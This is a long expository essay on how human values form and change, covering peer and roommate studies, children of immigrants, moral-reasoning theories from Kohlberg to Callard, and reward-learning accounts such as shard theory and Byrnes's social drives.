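Repeated questionnaires show that students changed after they arrived, which rules out one version of the homophily objection. Some of the women may still have been ready to change when they came, since they or their parents had chosen an experimental college. Evidence from colleges in general gives this possibility some support. In *Does College Influence Sociopolitical Attitudes?*, Campbell and Horowitz (2015) compared siblings with and without degrees, which removes much of the effect of family background. The graduates were more supportive of civil liberties and gender equality, but the apparent effect of college on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative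 came largely from their families.

### Roommates whom students did not choose

Many American universities put first-year students who have never met into the same room. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* points out that strangers cannot have chosen each other for being alike, so any later resemblance beyond chance needs another explanation.

*College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology* (Strother, Piston and colleagues, 2020) used this arrangement to study more than 1,600 students. Times Higher Education reports that the students attended two large universities and answered surveys seven months apart. The share calling themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%, and the share calling themselves conservative or far right rose from 18% to 19%. Only 24% changed their position at all, according to *College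 roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021). Yet roommates had become more alike. The average hardly moved and so did not show this influence, because a liberal and a conservative who shared a room each shifted a little towards the other.

Some of the convergence between roommates would appear even without influence. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, so a mismatched pair will look more alike on a second survey. To isolate influence, researchers need to compare students who started with the same views but got different roommates. They also need to measure the roommate's views before term, because later views might reflect something that happened to both students, such as a row in their hall of residence.

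This design deals with homophily better than any of the others, and it finds a small effect. That may be because most values are hard to shift, or because living with one roommate for seven months has a weak influence compared with spending four years in an isolated college where the most admired people all agree. The data are also old and stop at the end of the first year. Strother said in PsyPost's *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (2021) that they cannot show what happens later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted after the students stopped sharing a room. The finding is also uncertain because *Neither influence nor selection*, which followed political orientation and friendship in two other groups of students, found that students neither moved towards their friends' politics nor chose friends by them.

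Emotional closeness may matter more than physical proximity. One study of roommates who began as strangers found that binge drinking spread more between those who became best friends, as we would expect if identification were the cause. But the roommates chose whether to become friends, and some may have done so because they both liked to drink.

### The children of immigrants

Economists have separated inherited culture from present circumstances by comparing people who live in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. In *Culture* (2009), Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 US census to study women aged 30 to 40 who were born in the United States to parents from abroad. These women all faced American laws and employers, but they tended to work more if women in their parents' country had worked more in 1950, and to have more children if women there had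 had more.

Attitudes show a similar pattern to behaviours. In *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (2011), Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal found that immigrants in Europe were more supportive of reducing income differences if people in their birth country were also more supportive. The link was still strong among the immigrants' children.

Homophily among the children does not explain the result, because they cannot have chosen this influence. However, their parents, who chose to emigrate, may have been unusual among their compatriots. Parents also pass on genes, money and schooling along with customs. Fernández and Fogli tested whether differences in skills and education could explain their result and judged it unlikely. Genes are also a poor explanation, because the share of women who work can change greatly within a generation.

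These results may be consistent with the tiny share that the German twin study attributed to parents' values, since twin studies don't detect the effect of what nearly all parents in a country teach. Studies of immigrants' children compare group averages, which reflect shared teaching, whether it comes from parents, grandparents or neighbours. The Jain girl's parents may do little to make her differ from her Jain friends, even if they and their community are the reason she differs from the girl in Texas.

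## The view that values answer to reasons

The case of Megan Phelps-Roper suggests that arguments can lead people to give up the values of those around them. She grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, whose members picket soldiers' funerals and denounce homosexuality, and she left it in 2012. Kumar and May report in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that people she met on Twitter convinced her of the church's faults. She says she listened because they were kind, but that without their arguments she might never have changed her mind.

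This is one person's memory of her conversion, and by then the people on Twitter had become her friends. But she also had friends and family in the church, so friendship alone doesn't explain which side she took. Philosophers who think that values answer to reasons can accept that people get their first values from others, but they add that people can later examine those values and give up the ones they can't defend. The woman who stopped eating meat heard the argument about pigs from her friends, but she has presumably also heard arguments from them that she thought were bad. This view also helps explain how new values start, since somebody had to oppose slavery before anyone could copy him.

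### How reasoning might change a value

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made reasoning the centre of moral psychology from the 1960s onward. He asked children and adults whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and he paid more attention to their reasons than to their verdicts. He described six stages of moral reasoning, grouped into three levels. At the first level, young children judge an act by what will happen to the person who does it, so they might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he will go to prison. At the conventional level, people appeal to what their family or society expects. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles for judging the law itself. Kohlberg thought that children move up by learning to see a situation from other people's positions, which makes a self-centred answer harder to defend. But a higher stage may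 show only that someone argues better, since two people at the same stage can disagree about what Heinz should do.

The philosopher Peter Singer tells a similar story about whole societies in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Evolution gave people some concern for their relatives and their group. When they have to justify their conduct to the rest of the group, "because it suits me" persuades nobody, so they offer reasons that would hold for anyone in the same position. Once they accept such reasons, they find it hard to say why the reasons should apply only within their tribe or, Singer argues, their species. Consistency alone doesn't require this last step, since a villager can put his own village first without contradicting himself, as long as he allows other villagers to do the same. Singer also has to show that belonging to a village doesn't matter in itself.

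John Rawls described a method for testing such claims, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose she believes that in matters of life and death we should do whatever saves the most lives. She then imagines a surgeon who kills one healthy person and uses his organs to save five patients. She can accept the killing or restrict the principle, and then test the result against further cases. Kumar and May cite an experiment in which people became less confident of this principle after reading about the surgeon. The method doesn't guarantee a good result, because someone who starts with prejudices could end up only making them more consistent.

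### Treating like cases alike

Most people who change their minds never write down a principle. Kumar and another philosopher, Richmond Campbell, describe a simpler process they call consistency reasoning. A person compares two cases, finds no morally relevant difference between them, and changes her response to one.

Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells an example of moral consistency reasoning from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. They nursed him, although the Nazis would have murdered them for it, until the mother reluctantly concluded that they should hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were on the run. The thought of anyone giving up Marius repelled her, and she could see no relevant difference between him and Jan, so the family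 resolved to save Jan.

Campbell and Kumar call the mother's two judgements practically inconsistent, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if they were about the same case. The judgements did not logically contradict each other, because they were about different people.

Singer's argument about famine relief, published in 1972, works in this way too. Most people think that they must rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, even at the cost of a new suit. Many of them also think that they may spend money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad. Paulo divides the reasoning into five steps:

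1. Intuition gives a quick answer to each case: she must save the child in the pond, but she need not save the child abroad.
2. On reflection, she notices that the cases are similar and her answers differ. She looks for a difference that would justify this, such as distance, and asks herself whether distance matters morally.
3. If it doesn't seem to, she feels the inconsistency as discomfort and wants to resolve it.
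4. She can revise the answer that now seems weaker, which Singer expects to be the one about the child abroad. Or she can propose another difference, for example that many other people could help the child abroad, while only she can reach the pond.
5. To test this proposal, she changes the case. Singer imagines other people standing round the pond and doing nothing. If she must still wade in, the inaction of others is no excuse in the famine case either, and she starts again from the first step.

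She can also point out that the pond case requires only one rescue, whereas after every donation there is another hungry child. The matching case would be a pond where she finds a child drowning every morning for the rest of her life. Many people would be less sure that she must ruin a suit every day. This weakens the argument for giving away most of one's income but leaves a strong argument for giving some.

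Consistency doesn't settle which answer she should give up, either. She could restore it by deciding that she may let the child in the pond drown. Hardly anyone does this, because people hold the judgement about the pond much more firmly than the one about donating. The argument therefore depends on a concern for children that she already has. Her priorities have changed if she goes on putting strangers' lives before her own comforts for years, but probably not if she makes one donation to get rid of the discomfort.

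Paulo gives two motives for caring about consistency. People want to think of themselves as reliable, and they distrust anyone whose moral responses they cannot predict. Both motives can fail when people deal with someone outside their group. Jan was a fellow Norwegian, and if the family had seen him as an outsider, Marius's question might have had no effect.

The experimental support is thin. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) found that Campbell and Kumar rely on three papers, all about versions of the trolley problem. In one of them, people judged whether to divert a danger so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to save five people by killing one with direct physical contact. Those who considered the physical killing first judged the diversion more harshly, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Kumar and May think these people were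 making their answers consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* treats the same effect as a lapse in clear thinking that even professional philosophers are prone to. Both may be right, since people can make their answers consistent and still reach a verdict that depends on which question came first. Rehren and Blunden add that nobody has measured how often people reason like this in daily life, or whether the changes last.

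### Haidt's social intuitionist model

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement it seems to support. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, although the story rules this out. Many end by saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is, a state Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. He compares them to lawyers building a case for a client, though they think of themselves as judges.

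His model has six links between intuitions (quick judgements that come without conscious reasoning), reasoning and other people. A family argument about eating meat can illustrate all six.

| Link | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgement | A feeling of approval or disapproval produces a judgement at once | A woman sees a film of a pig farm and feels that it is wrong |
| 2. Post hoc reasoning | She looks for arguments for the judgement she has already made | She reads about how intelligent pigs are |
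| 3. Reasoned persuasion | She offers arguments to someone else, which work if they trigger a new intuition in him | She asks her brother whether he would keep his dog in a crate |
| 4. Social persuasion | The judgements of friends and allies influence him directly, without argument | He thinks worse of bacon because his friends do |
| 5. Reasoned judgement | He overrides a weak intuition by logic | He has no strong feelings about pigs, works through the argument and accepts it |
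| 6. Private reflection | While thinking, he has a new intuition that conflicts with the old one | He imagines being the pig |

Haidt thinks that the first four links account for most moral judgment and that the last two are rare, except perhaps among philosophers. He therefore allows that people's arguments change minds, but mostly other people's minds rather than their own. For the social link, he cites studies such as Newcomb's of Bennington as evidence that a group can shape what its members privately think.

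On this model, two people who discuss an issue will probably move closer together if at least one of them has no strong feeling about it, especially if they like each other. If both start with strong and opposed feelings, as they often do about abortion, each will answer the other's arguments with more of their own, and they may end up further apart. Haidt cites a study in which students with firm opinions on the death penalty read evidence for both sides. They accepted the evidence that supported their view and looked hard for faults in the rest.

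This lets Haidt explain Kohlberg's results. In Kohlberg's interviews, a stranger challenges each answer about Heinz, so participants have to reason far more than they would among friends. Haidt presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. It describes how people make moral judgements and leaves open how they should.

### Rationalist replies

Kumar and May argue that dumbfounded people may have better reasons than they can put into words. Julie and Mark took a risk, and we can object to a risk that turned out well, as we do when a drunk driver gets home safely. In experiments that Kumar and May cite, people took risk into account when they judged broken taboos. Others may already have a reason, that incest is wrong, and get stuck only because they think the researcher wants them to justify the rule itself. Dumbfounding may also be unusual, since people can easily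 say why assault is wrong.

Some of the evidence that emotion drives moral judgement has also weakened. In several experiments, a foul smell or a bitter drink seemed to make people's moral judgements harsher. A later analysis of published and unpublished studies found that the effect was tiny at best and probably came from selective publication. This doesn't show that reasoning drives moral judgement instead.

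Another reply is that people reason without noticing. May and Kumar give the example of a man who resolves to avoid Mr Williams and, seeing him in a lobby ten days later, jumps behind a wall. Haidt defines reasoning as conscious, so the dispute is partly about definitions. But the two sides should still disagree about what happens when a person's beliefs about the facts change. If her disapproval of Julie and Mark comes from an unnoticed estimate of risk, it should soften once she is convinced there was none.

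Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that deliberate thought can interrupt the link from intuition to judgement. In an experiment she describes, people listened to an elderly woman, Hilda, talk about herself. Participants whose chance of a cash prize depended on working with Hilda described her in less stereotyped terms than the others did. They were also slower to switch off a light whenever it came on, which suggests they were thinking harder about her. Fine adds that a quick judgement may be old reasoning that has become automatic. A woman who once worked out why she objects to factory farms may later recoil from a bacon advertisement immediately, and a psychologist who sees only the recoil will miss the reasoning. The Hilda experiment shows that people can check their first impressions when money depends on it, but it doesn't show how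 often they check their values without that incentive.

Haidt could say that in the Baalsrud case, Marius made his mother imagine him in danger, and the new feeling was stronger than the old one. Campbell and Kumar would answer that the feeling carried over to Jan because she found no relevant difference between him and Marius. An equally vivid case with a relevant difference would help to decide between these explanations. If imagining Marius on the run after committing a murder had changed her mind about Jan just as easily, consistency would explain little of the change.

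### Whether a reason can give someone a value she lacks

In all these examples, the person who changed her mind already cared about something, such as her son, a drowning child or a dog. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that this must be so. On his view, we can learn by reasoning that an act will kill innocent people, but this gives us no motive to refrain unless we care about them. In Hume's example, a man who is asked why he exercises says that he wants to be healthy. Asked why he wants that, he says that illness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Hume wrote, in a passage that Haidt quotes, that ultimate ends "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments and affections of mankind".

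Bernard Williams developed this idea in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by sound deliberation from what she already cares about. Deliberation can correct her beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in front of him, even if he thinks it is gin. Deliberation can also include imagining an outcome more fully or finding a way to combine two aims. In one of Williams's examples, Owen Wingrave's family wants him to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation would lead him from his present concerns to wanting to enlist, Williams says, he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family tells him.

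Critics reply that a man who is cruel to his wife has a reason to stop whether or not he cares about her. They may be right about what he ought to do, but a reason unconnected to any of his motives can't explain how he came to change. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, also gives argument a limited role. Philosophers can show people what follows from a moral position and so help them weigh the drawbacks of holding it, but logic can't determine which premises to begin with.

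This still leaves room for large changes. Phelps-Roper's friends found inconsistencies in what she already believed, and by following these up she came to reject much of what she had grown up with. It is harder to see how deliberation could lead someone to love a child she doesn't yet have, or music that bores her.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some values come only with experience. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted tell you they love it, but say you have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what you care about most and teaches you what something is like when you could not have learned this any other way. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

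Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, shows where the difficulty lies. A woman is supposed to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose she rates her life without a child at 6. She thinks that life as a parent has a 70% chance of being worth 9 to her and a 30% chance of being worth 2. The expected value of having a child is then:

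0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9

This is more than 6, so she should have the child. Paul objects that she cannot assign the 9 and the 2, because she doesn't know what those lives would be like. The child would also change the preferences she uses to score them. A life without free evenings might be worth 4 to her now and 9 to the mother she would become, and it isn't obvious which score she should use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* collects several replies. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger brother knows a good deal about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can draw on babysitting to imagine being a parent. *Expecting the Unexpected*, by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, argues that partial knowledge of this kind is often enough for a rational choice.

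Paul replies to Harman that a person who really knows what parenthood is like has already had the transformative experience. This protects her claim but leaves open how many first-time parents have a transformative experience at all. Her argument is stronger for people who gain or lose a sense, because nothing in their past is much like the new experience. Sarah Moss also defends Paul, arguing that a woman may know that half of all mothers found childbirth miraculous without knowing whether she is like those mothers in the ways that matter. Even a perfect forecast would not tell her whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would have as a mother.

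If Paul is right, reasons explain less about how people's values change than they seem to. A couple can deliberate for years about having a baby, but living with the baby is what changes their values.

### Aspiration

Agnes Callard objects that Paul treats a change of values as a leap. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, that people who become parents have usually imagined parenthood, watched other people's children and wondered about having their own for some time. Their decision is one part of a longer process. Callard calls such a process aspiration when a person works to acquire a value she does not yet fully grasp.

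Callard's main example is a student in a music class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and compares her with Brad, who wants only a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, and she has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. But she would refuse a shortcut to the grade that brought her no closer to loving music. Callard says Jane acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet have. Part of the reason, such as the grade, appeals to her as she is now, while the rest will be fully understood only by the person she is trying to become.

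In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that such reasons do not fit Williams's account, because learning to value something new is different from satisfying the values one already has. Jane is embarrassed that grades matter to her and wants other motives. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard said that Jane's dissatisfaction is an attempt to acquire a desire, not just another desire she has.

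Katsafanas thinks ordinary desires are enough. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. As he got fitter, it hurt less and he noticed more to enjoy, until he loved running itself. At every stage he had enough reason to run, though the reasons changed. Jane can also say that people she respects love music and that she wants to find out why. Few people fully understand their goals, so she doesn't need a special kind of reason just because she only partly understands hers.

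Katsafanas seems to be right about this. Jane already wants to become someone who loves music, and that seems to be both a present desire and an attempt to acquire a new one. Williams could therefore accept her case. Callard's account is more useful as a description of what people do when they try to change their values. They take classes, find mentors, repeat things they don't enjoy and pretend, even to themselves, to enjoy them. Katsafanas also notices that all of Callard's aspirants have models to follow. Jane is copying other people, but she has chosen whom to copy and has some idea why.

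Callard's claim that nobody can aspire to bad values does not suit psychology. She argues that aspiration is a form of learning and that people cannot learn what isn't so. Yet a recruit who wants to become as ruthless as the rest of his gang may find a mentor, practise, and pretend to enjoy being ruthless until he does.

### What each side should expect to find

If the woman gave up meat because an argument about how much pigs feel convinced her, proof that they feel nothing should lead her to eat pork again. Haidt would expect her to find another argument and keep avoiding meat. He would also expect the original argument to work better on someone who had never thought about pigs than on a farmer's daughter who is proud of her family's pigs.

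Both sides expect people to listen more to a friend than to a stranger, so confirming this would do little to decide between them. In a more informative test, the same friend would give some people a good argument and others a bad one that stirs the same feelings. Kumar and May should expect the good argument to persuade more people, while on Haidt's model the difference should be small.

The reasons view is harder to test if arguments change values slowly. Kumar and May compare moral arguments to avocado trees, which take years to bear fruit, so a weak effect an hour after reading an essay doesn't count heavily against the view, though it doesn't support it either. A fair test would have to follow the same people for a long time, and philosophy courses come closer to this than most persuasion experiments. If reasoning changes values, ethics students should come to differ from similar students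 who didn't take the course in what they think, and perhaps in what they eat or give to charity. Haidt would expect most ethics students to leave with much the same values and better arguments for them.

Hume and Williams would expect the drowning-child argument to increase donations only among people who already care at least a little about strangers. Paul would expect new parents to change in ways they hadn't predicted, even if they had read a lot and asked many questions beforehand. Callard would expect many people who love classical music to remember making themselves listen to it when it still bored them.

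## The view that values are built up by reward

Jane, the student who wants to love classical music, promises herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. Callard is interested in the person Jane hopes to become, but a psychologist of learning would also ask how the chocolate affects her. If chocolate follows enough symphonies, Jane may begin to look forward to the music itself, and she may eventually listen without the reward.

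According to the view that reward builds values, most of what people care about developed from a few inborn likes and dislikes. Babies find some things pleasant or unpleasant from the start, such as sugar, warmth, pain and perhaps a smiling face. These experiences strengthen some habits of thought and action and weaken others, and over decades this process leads an adult to care about things like justice or gardening. The view allows a role for temperament, which may affect how strong each reward is, and for other people, who provide many of the rewards. It still needs an explanation of how rewards as simple as sugar lead to values as abstract as justice.

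### The learning rule

Suppose a boy called Tom lends a friend his toy lorry, the friend smiles, and Tom finds the smile rewarding. Call the size of this reward r, and call the reward he expects from sharing V. After each occasion, V moves part of the way towards r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience counts. If α is 0.2, a smile is worth 1 and Tom starts with no expectations, his first three smiles have this effect:

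0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2

0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36

0.36 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.488

The steps get smaller because the prediction error, r − V, shrinks as Tom comes to expect the smile. After ten smiles, V is about 0.89. If the friend stops smiling after the third time, V falls to 0.39, then 0.31, then 0.25.

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a version of this rule in 1972 to explain how animals learn from signals. Some of the best evidence for it came in the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys' brains. The cells fired when the monkeys got juice they didn't expect. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the cells almost stopped firing when it was due. Their activity therefore followed the prediction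 error, which is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for an expected one and negative when an expected reward doesn't come. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues found that people given a drug that raises dopamine learned to pick money-winning symbols more successfully than people given one that blocks it. Human brains therefore seem to use something like the rule, at least for small sums over a few minutes.

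V is only a forecast about one act with one friend, and the rule predicts that Tom will stop sharing if nobody smiles. But a boy who values kindness shares even with children he has never met, and sometimes when nobody will find out.

An extension of the rule, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, helps a little. It counts the prospect of a reward as partly rewarding:

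V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V′ is the reward Tom expects from the situation he reaches next, and γ discounts that reward for the wait. Fetching the lorry from his bedroom brings no smile, but it leads to sharing, which now has a V of 0.488. If γ is 0.9, the V of fetching the lorry rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.488, or about 0.09, the first time he does it. Acts many steps away from any reward can become attractive this way, as long as the chain ends in a reward such as the smile.

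### Credit assignment

Just before the smile, Tom noticed that his friend looked sad. He handed over the lorry and made an engine noise, and he was wearing red boots. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of a learner's thoughts, motives or acts a reward strengthens. Tom may grow up kind if the smile strengthens his attention to other children's sadness, or ingratiating if it strengthens giving things to people who can do him favours. At the age of three he would share equally often in either case, so his parents couldn't tell which was happening.

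Experiments on animals show part of how this works. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone. The noise already predicted the shock, so there was no prediction error from which they could learn about the light. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the design in 2013 with sugar water in place of shocks, and stimulated the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived. These rats did learn about the redundant signal, which is good evidence that the error signal causes the learning. By the same logic, once Tom expects a smile for sharing, he should give his boots little credit for the smile.

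These experiments concern lights and noises, so they do not show how a child's brain would separate two motives for the same act. That separation matters much more for the child's values.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, proposed shard theory in 2022. Both work on AI safety, and AXRP (2023), a podcast on that subject, introduces the theory as being about what AI training and human learning have in common. Their claims about people can be judged separately from their claims about AI.

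Proponents of this view argue that values begin with crude reward circuits. A gene can't directly wire in a fear of death, they say, because each brain stores its concept of death in different cells, and a baby has no such concept. Genes can build circuits that respond to simple signals, such as sugar on the tongue, but values that depend on more complex concepts have to be learned.

David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a baby whose first movements are mostly random. By luck he gets a lollipop onto his tongue, and the sugar sets off a reward circuit. Udell guesses that the circuit then strengthens whatever brain activity began in the last 30 seconds. This method of assigning credit is sloppy, so it will also strengthen a random kick. But kicking seldom leads to sugar again, while reaching for a bright red disc often does. The baby ends up with a habit of reaching for red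 discs when he sees them. If crying brings the disc closer, the two habits combine.

A shard is an influence on choice that forms in this way and becomes active in certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives a social example. A friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, and repeated smiles build up a "friendship" shard. On this theory, we should expect a man to be generous at home and ruthless at the office if different habits were rewarded in each place. A shard that is active in only one place isn't a value as Schwartz defines it, though one that many situations activate comes close.

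As the child learns how the world works, his habits begin to draw on that knowledge and he starts to plan. Udell uses bargaining between an adult's shards as a metaphor for how competing concerns determine what a person does. In his example, a student turns down the top law school that accepted her because she dislikes her own egotism and thinks the school would feed it. She makes this choice while her other concerns still outweigh her ambition. Similarly, a drinker might take the long way home to avoid the pub, because the sight of it may activate the habit he has been keeping in check.

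Udell describes moral philosophy as a search for one rule that gives an acceptable answer in every situation where people already have a strong concern. Outside those situations, nothing in their past determines what the rule should be. This would explain why moral theories tend to agree about lying to a friend but disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five patients.

Research on conditioning supports some of this. Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food repulsive by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less, so they had been acting partly on what they expected to get. Adams found that rats with very long training kept pressing. Animals therefore have habits tied to a situation as well as plans, but in these rats the plans came first, the opposite of the order in shard theory. Small children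 fit the theory better. Ulrike Klossek and colleagues taught children aged one to four to touch pictures on a screen to see different cartoons, then showed them one cartoon until they tired of it. The older children then touched the picture for that cartoon less, but the youngest did not.

*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research of this kind and finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, such as an instruction or a new understanding that changes many responses together. For example, someone who hears that a mushroom is poisonous doesn't need to unlearn her liking for it one meal at a time.

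Udell admits a related gap in the reward view. A woman may realise at forty that she treated a school friend badly, and behave differently from then on, though nobody has rewarded or punished her. If crude circuits determine what gets reinforced, her better understanding shouldn't help them do so. Her change is unsurprising on the view that people change their values for reasons.

### Why people do not simply want reward

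Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that even if reward forms all our values, it doesn't follow that we are really after reward. For example, rewarding a learner for picking up litter strengthens its ability to notice litter and its tendency to put litter away. The learner may end up caring about litter without ever having represented the reward.

Udell cites as evidence that most people avoid heroin, even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits, because they can foresee what it would do to everything else they care about. But someone who wanted only pleasure might also avoid heroin, for fear of losing forty years of other pleasures. A better example is a mother offered an otherwise harmless pill that would make her happier but end her love for her children. Few mothers would take it, because they would judge it by what they care about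 now, and the extra happiness wouldn't make up for losing that love.

Critics reply that Turner's argument fits simple learning systems better than it fits people, who can think about pleasure and plan to get it. Some people do pursue pleasure this way, and hedonism is one of Schwartz's ten values. But if reward were the hidden aim of everything people do, it would be hard to explain why hedonism is only one of the ten and why many people rank it low.

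Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, describes choice in a way that avoids the problem. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes (2023) imagines Carol deciding whether to take cocaine. He thinks her choice depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind. That appeal can differ from how much pleasure the drug would bring her, and even from how much pleasure she expects.

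### Byrnes's social drives

Byrnes agrees that people learn nearly all their concepts and desires, but he thinks the inborn drives include some social ones as well as simple ones like a taste for sugar. He divides the brain into a large learning part, which includes the cortex, and a smaller steering part, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely specify the steering part, which contains the inborn drives.

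He therefore has to explain how a primitive circuit could respond to something as abstract as an insult. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, his 2024 essay, starts with a simpler case. A circuit in the brainstem responds to anything that skitters like a spider. It gives a woman a jolt and pulls her attention from a daydream about Taylor Swift to the spider. A learning circuit then connects the jolt with what she is now thinking about, the spider. Later, hearing that there is a spider behind her is enough to set off the jolt. Byrnes thinks that other circuits respond to faces and voices, and that similar learning lets just thinking of a friend trigger an inborn reaction.

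*Social drives 1* (November 2025) divides the resulting rewards into four types, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about the one receiving the reward.

| What the other person is thinking about | Friend, or someone admired | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Something else | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their pain feels bad | Schadenfreude Reward: their pain feels good |
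| Oneself | Approval Reward: their liking feels good and their dislike feels bad | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

Sympathy doesn't always lead to help. A man who finds a friend's misery painful to watch can relieve his own distress by comforting her, but also by avoiding her or deciding that she deserves to suffer.

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains more of human life than the others, because people can get it by imagining how they look to someone they admire. He suggests some people do this thousands of times a day and call the feeling pride. Approval Reward would help explain why Tom shares in secret. If picturing his friend's pleasure gives him a reward of 0.3, V will settle at 0.3 instead of falling to 0. Approval Reward would also explain why teenagers copy people slightly older than themselves and ignore the middle-aged.

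The same process may affect which desires people see as their own. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) lists the common feeling that desires and urges come from different places. The woman who gave up meat may think of her concern for pigs as part of who she is, and of her craving for bacon as an urge that gets in the way. If all her friends admired a hearty appetite, Byrnes would expect her to be more likely to see the craving as part of who she is and the concern as the urge that gets in the way.

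A value need not begin with other people's approval. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two ways someone could come to take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses. She may have picked it up from older girls she admired, or she may have loved the films so much that knowing about them became part of how she saw herself. The essay also includes a dialogue about whether approval can keep people honest when they are sure they won't be caught. Byrnes says that he pictures being caught when he is tempted to lie, which suggests that his honesty may depend on some real risk. Yet people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Byrnes leaves the question open. Experiments on how people behave in private would be a better guide than introspection.

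Much of this is conjecture, as Byrnes says. He is confident about the spider circuit and the learning that extends it, but much less confident about particular social drives. Nobody has identified the neurons that he thinks mark a person as friend or enemy. There are also rival accounts of how norms spread. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes the more modest claim that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the idea that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules. Byrnes's drives could exist even if Heyes is right, because they respond to other people's feelings, and people learn the rules.

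### Values as concepts from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, accepts much of shard theory but thinks it gives too little weight to language. Over many generations, large groups developed ideas such as fairness, honour and rights to help strangers live together. A child picks these up largely by learning to predict what people say, much as she learns that "salt" goes with "pepper". Inborn drives give these ideas their emotional force, and language lets people apply the ideas to things the drives can't detect.

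Learning from language helps explain much that reward alone leaves unexplained. Adults don't reward a child for supporting an independent judiciary, but by sixteen she may care about it, after hearing "fair", "judge" and "bribe" in thousands of sentences. It also helps explain why the Jain girl in Gujarat values non-violence, since she learns a word for it long before she could work out the principle from her own rewards.

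But predicting what people say about a value is different from holding that value. An atheist who studies Catholic theology may know what a believer would call a sin and feel no guilt about committing one. Millidge needs the inborn drives to explain this difference, so his view depends on something like Byrnes's account of how feelings attach to ideas.

### Reward as evidence about one's values

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest instead that people treat reward as evidence about what they value, much as they treat a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature. Either can be wrong. If a woman with a heavy cold finds the food at her favourite restaurant dull, she doesn't conclude that she has stopped liking it.

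The learning rule can represent this if α varies with how much she trusts the feeling. Suppose she expects 0.8 from the restaurant and tonight's meal is worth 0.2. With the usual α of 0.2, her expectation falls to 0.68. If she blames the cold and α drops to 0.02, her expectation falls only to 0.788.

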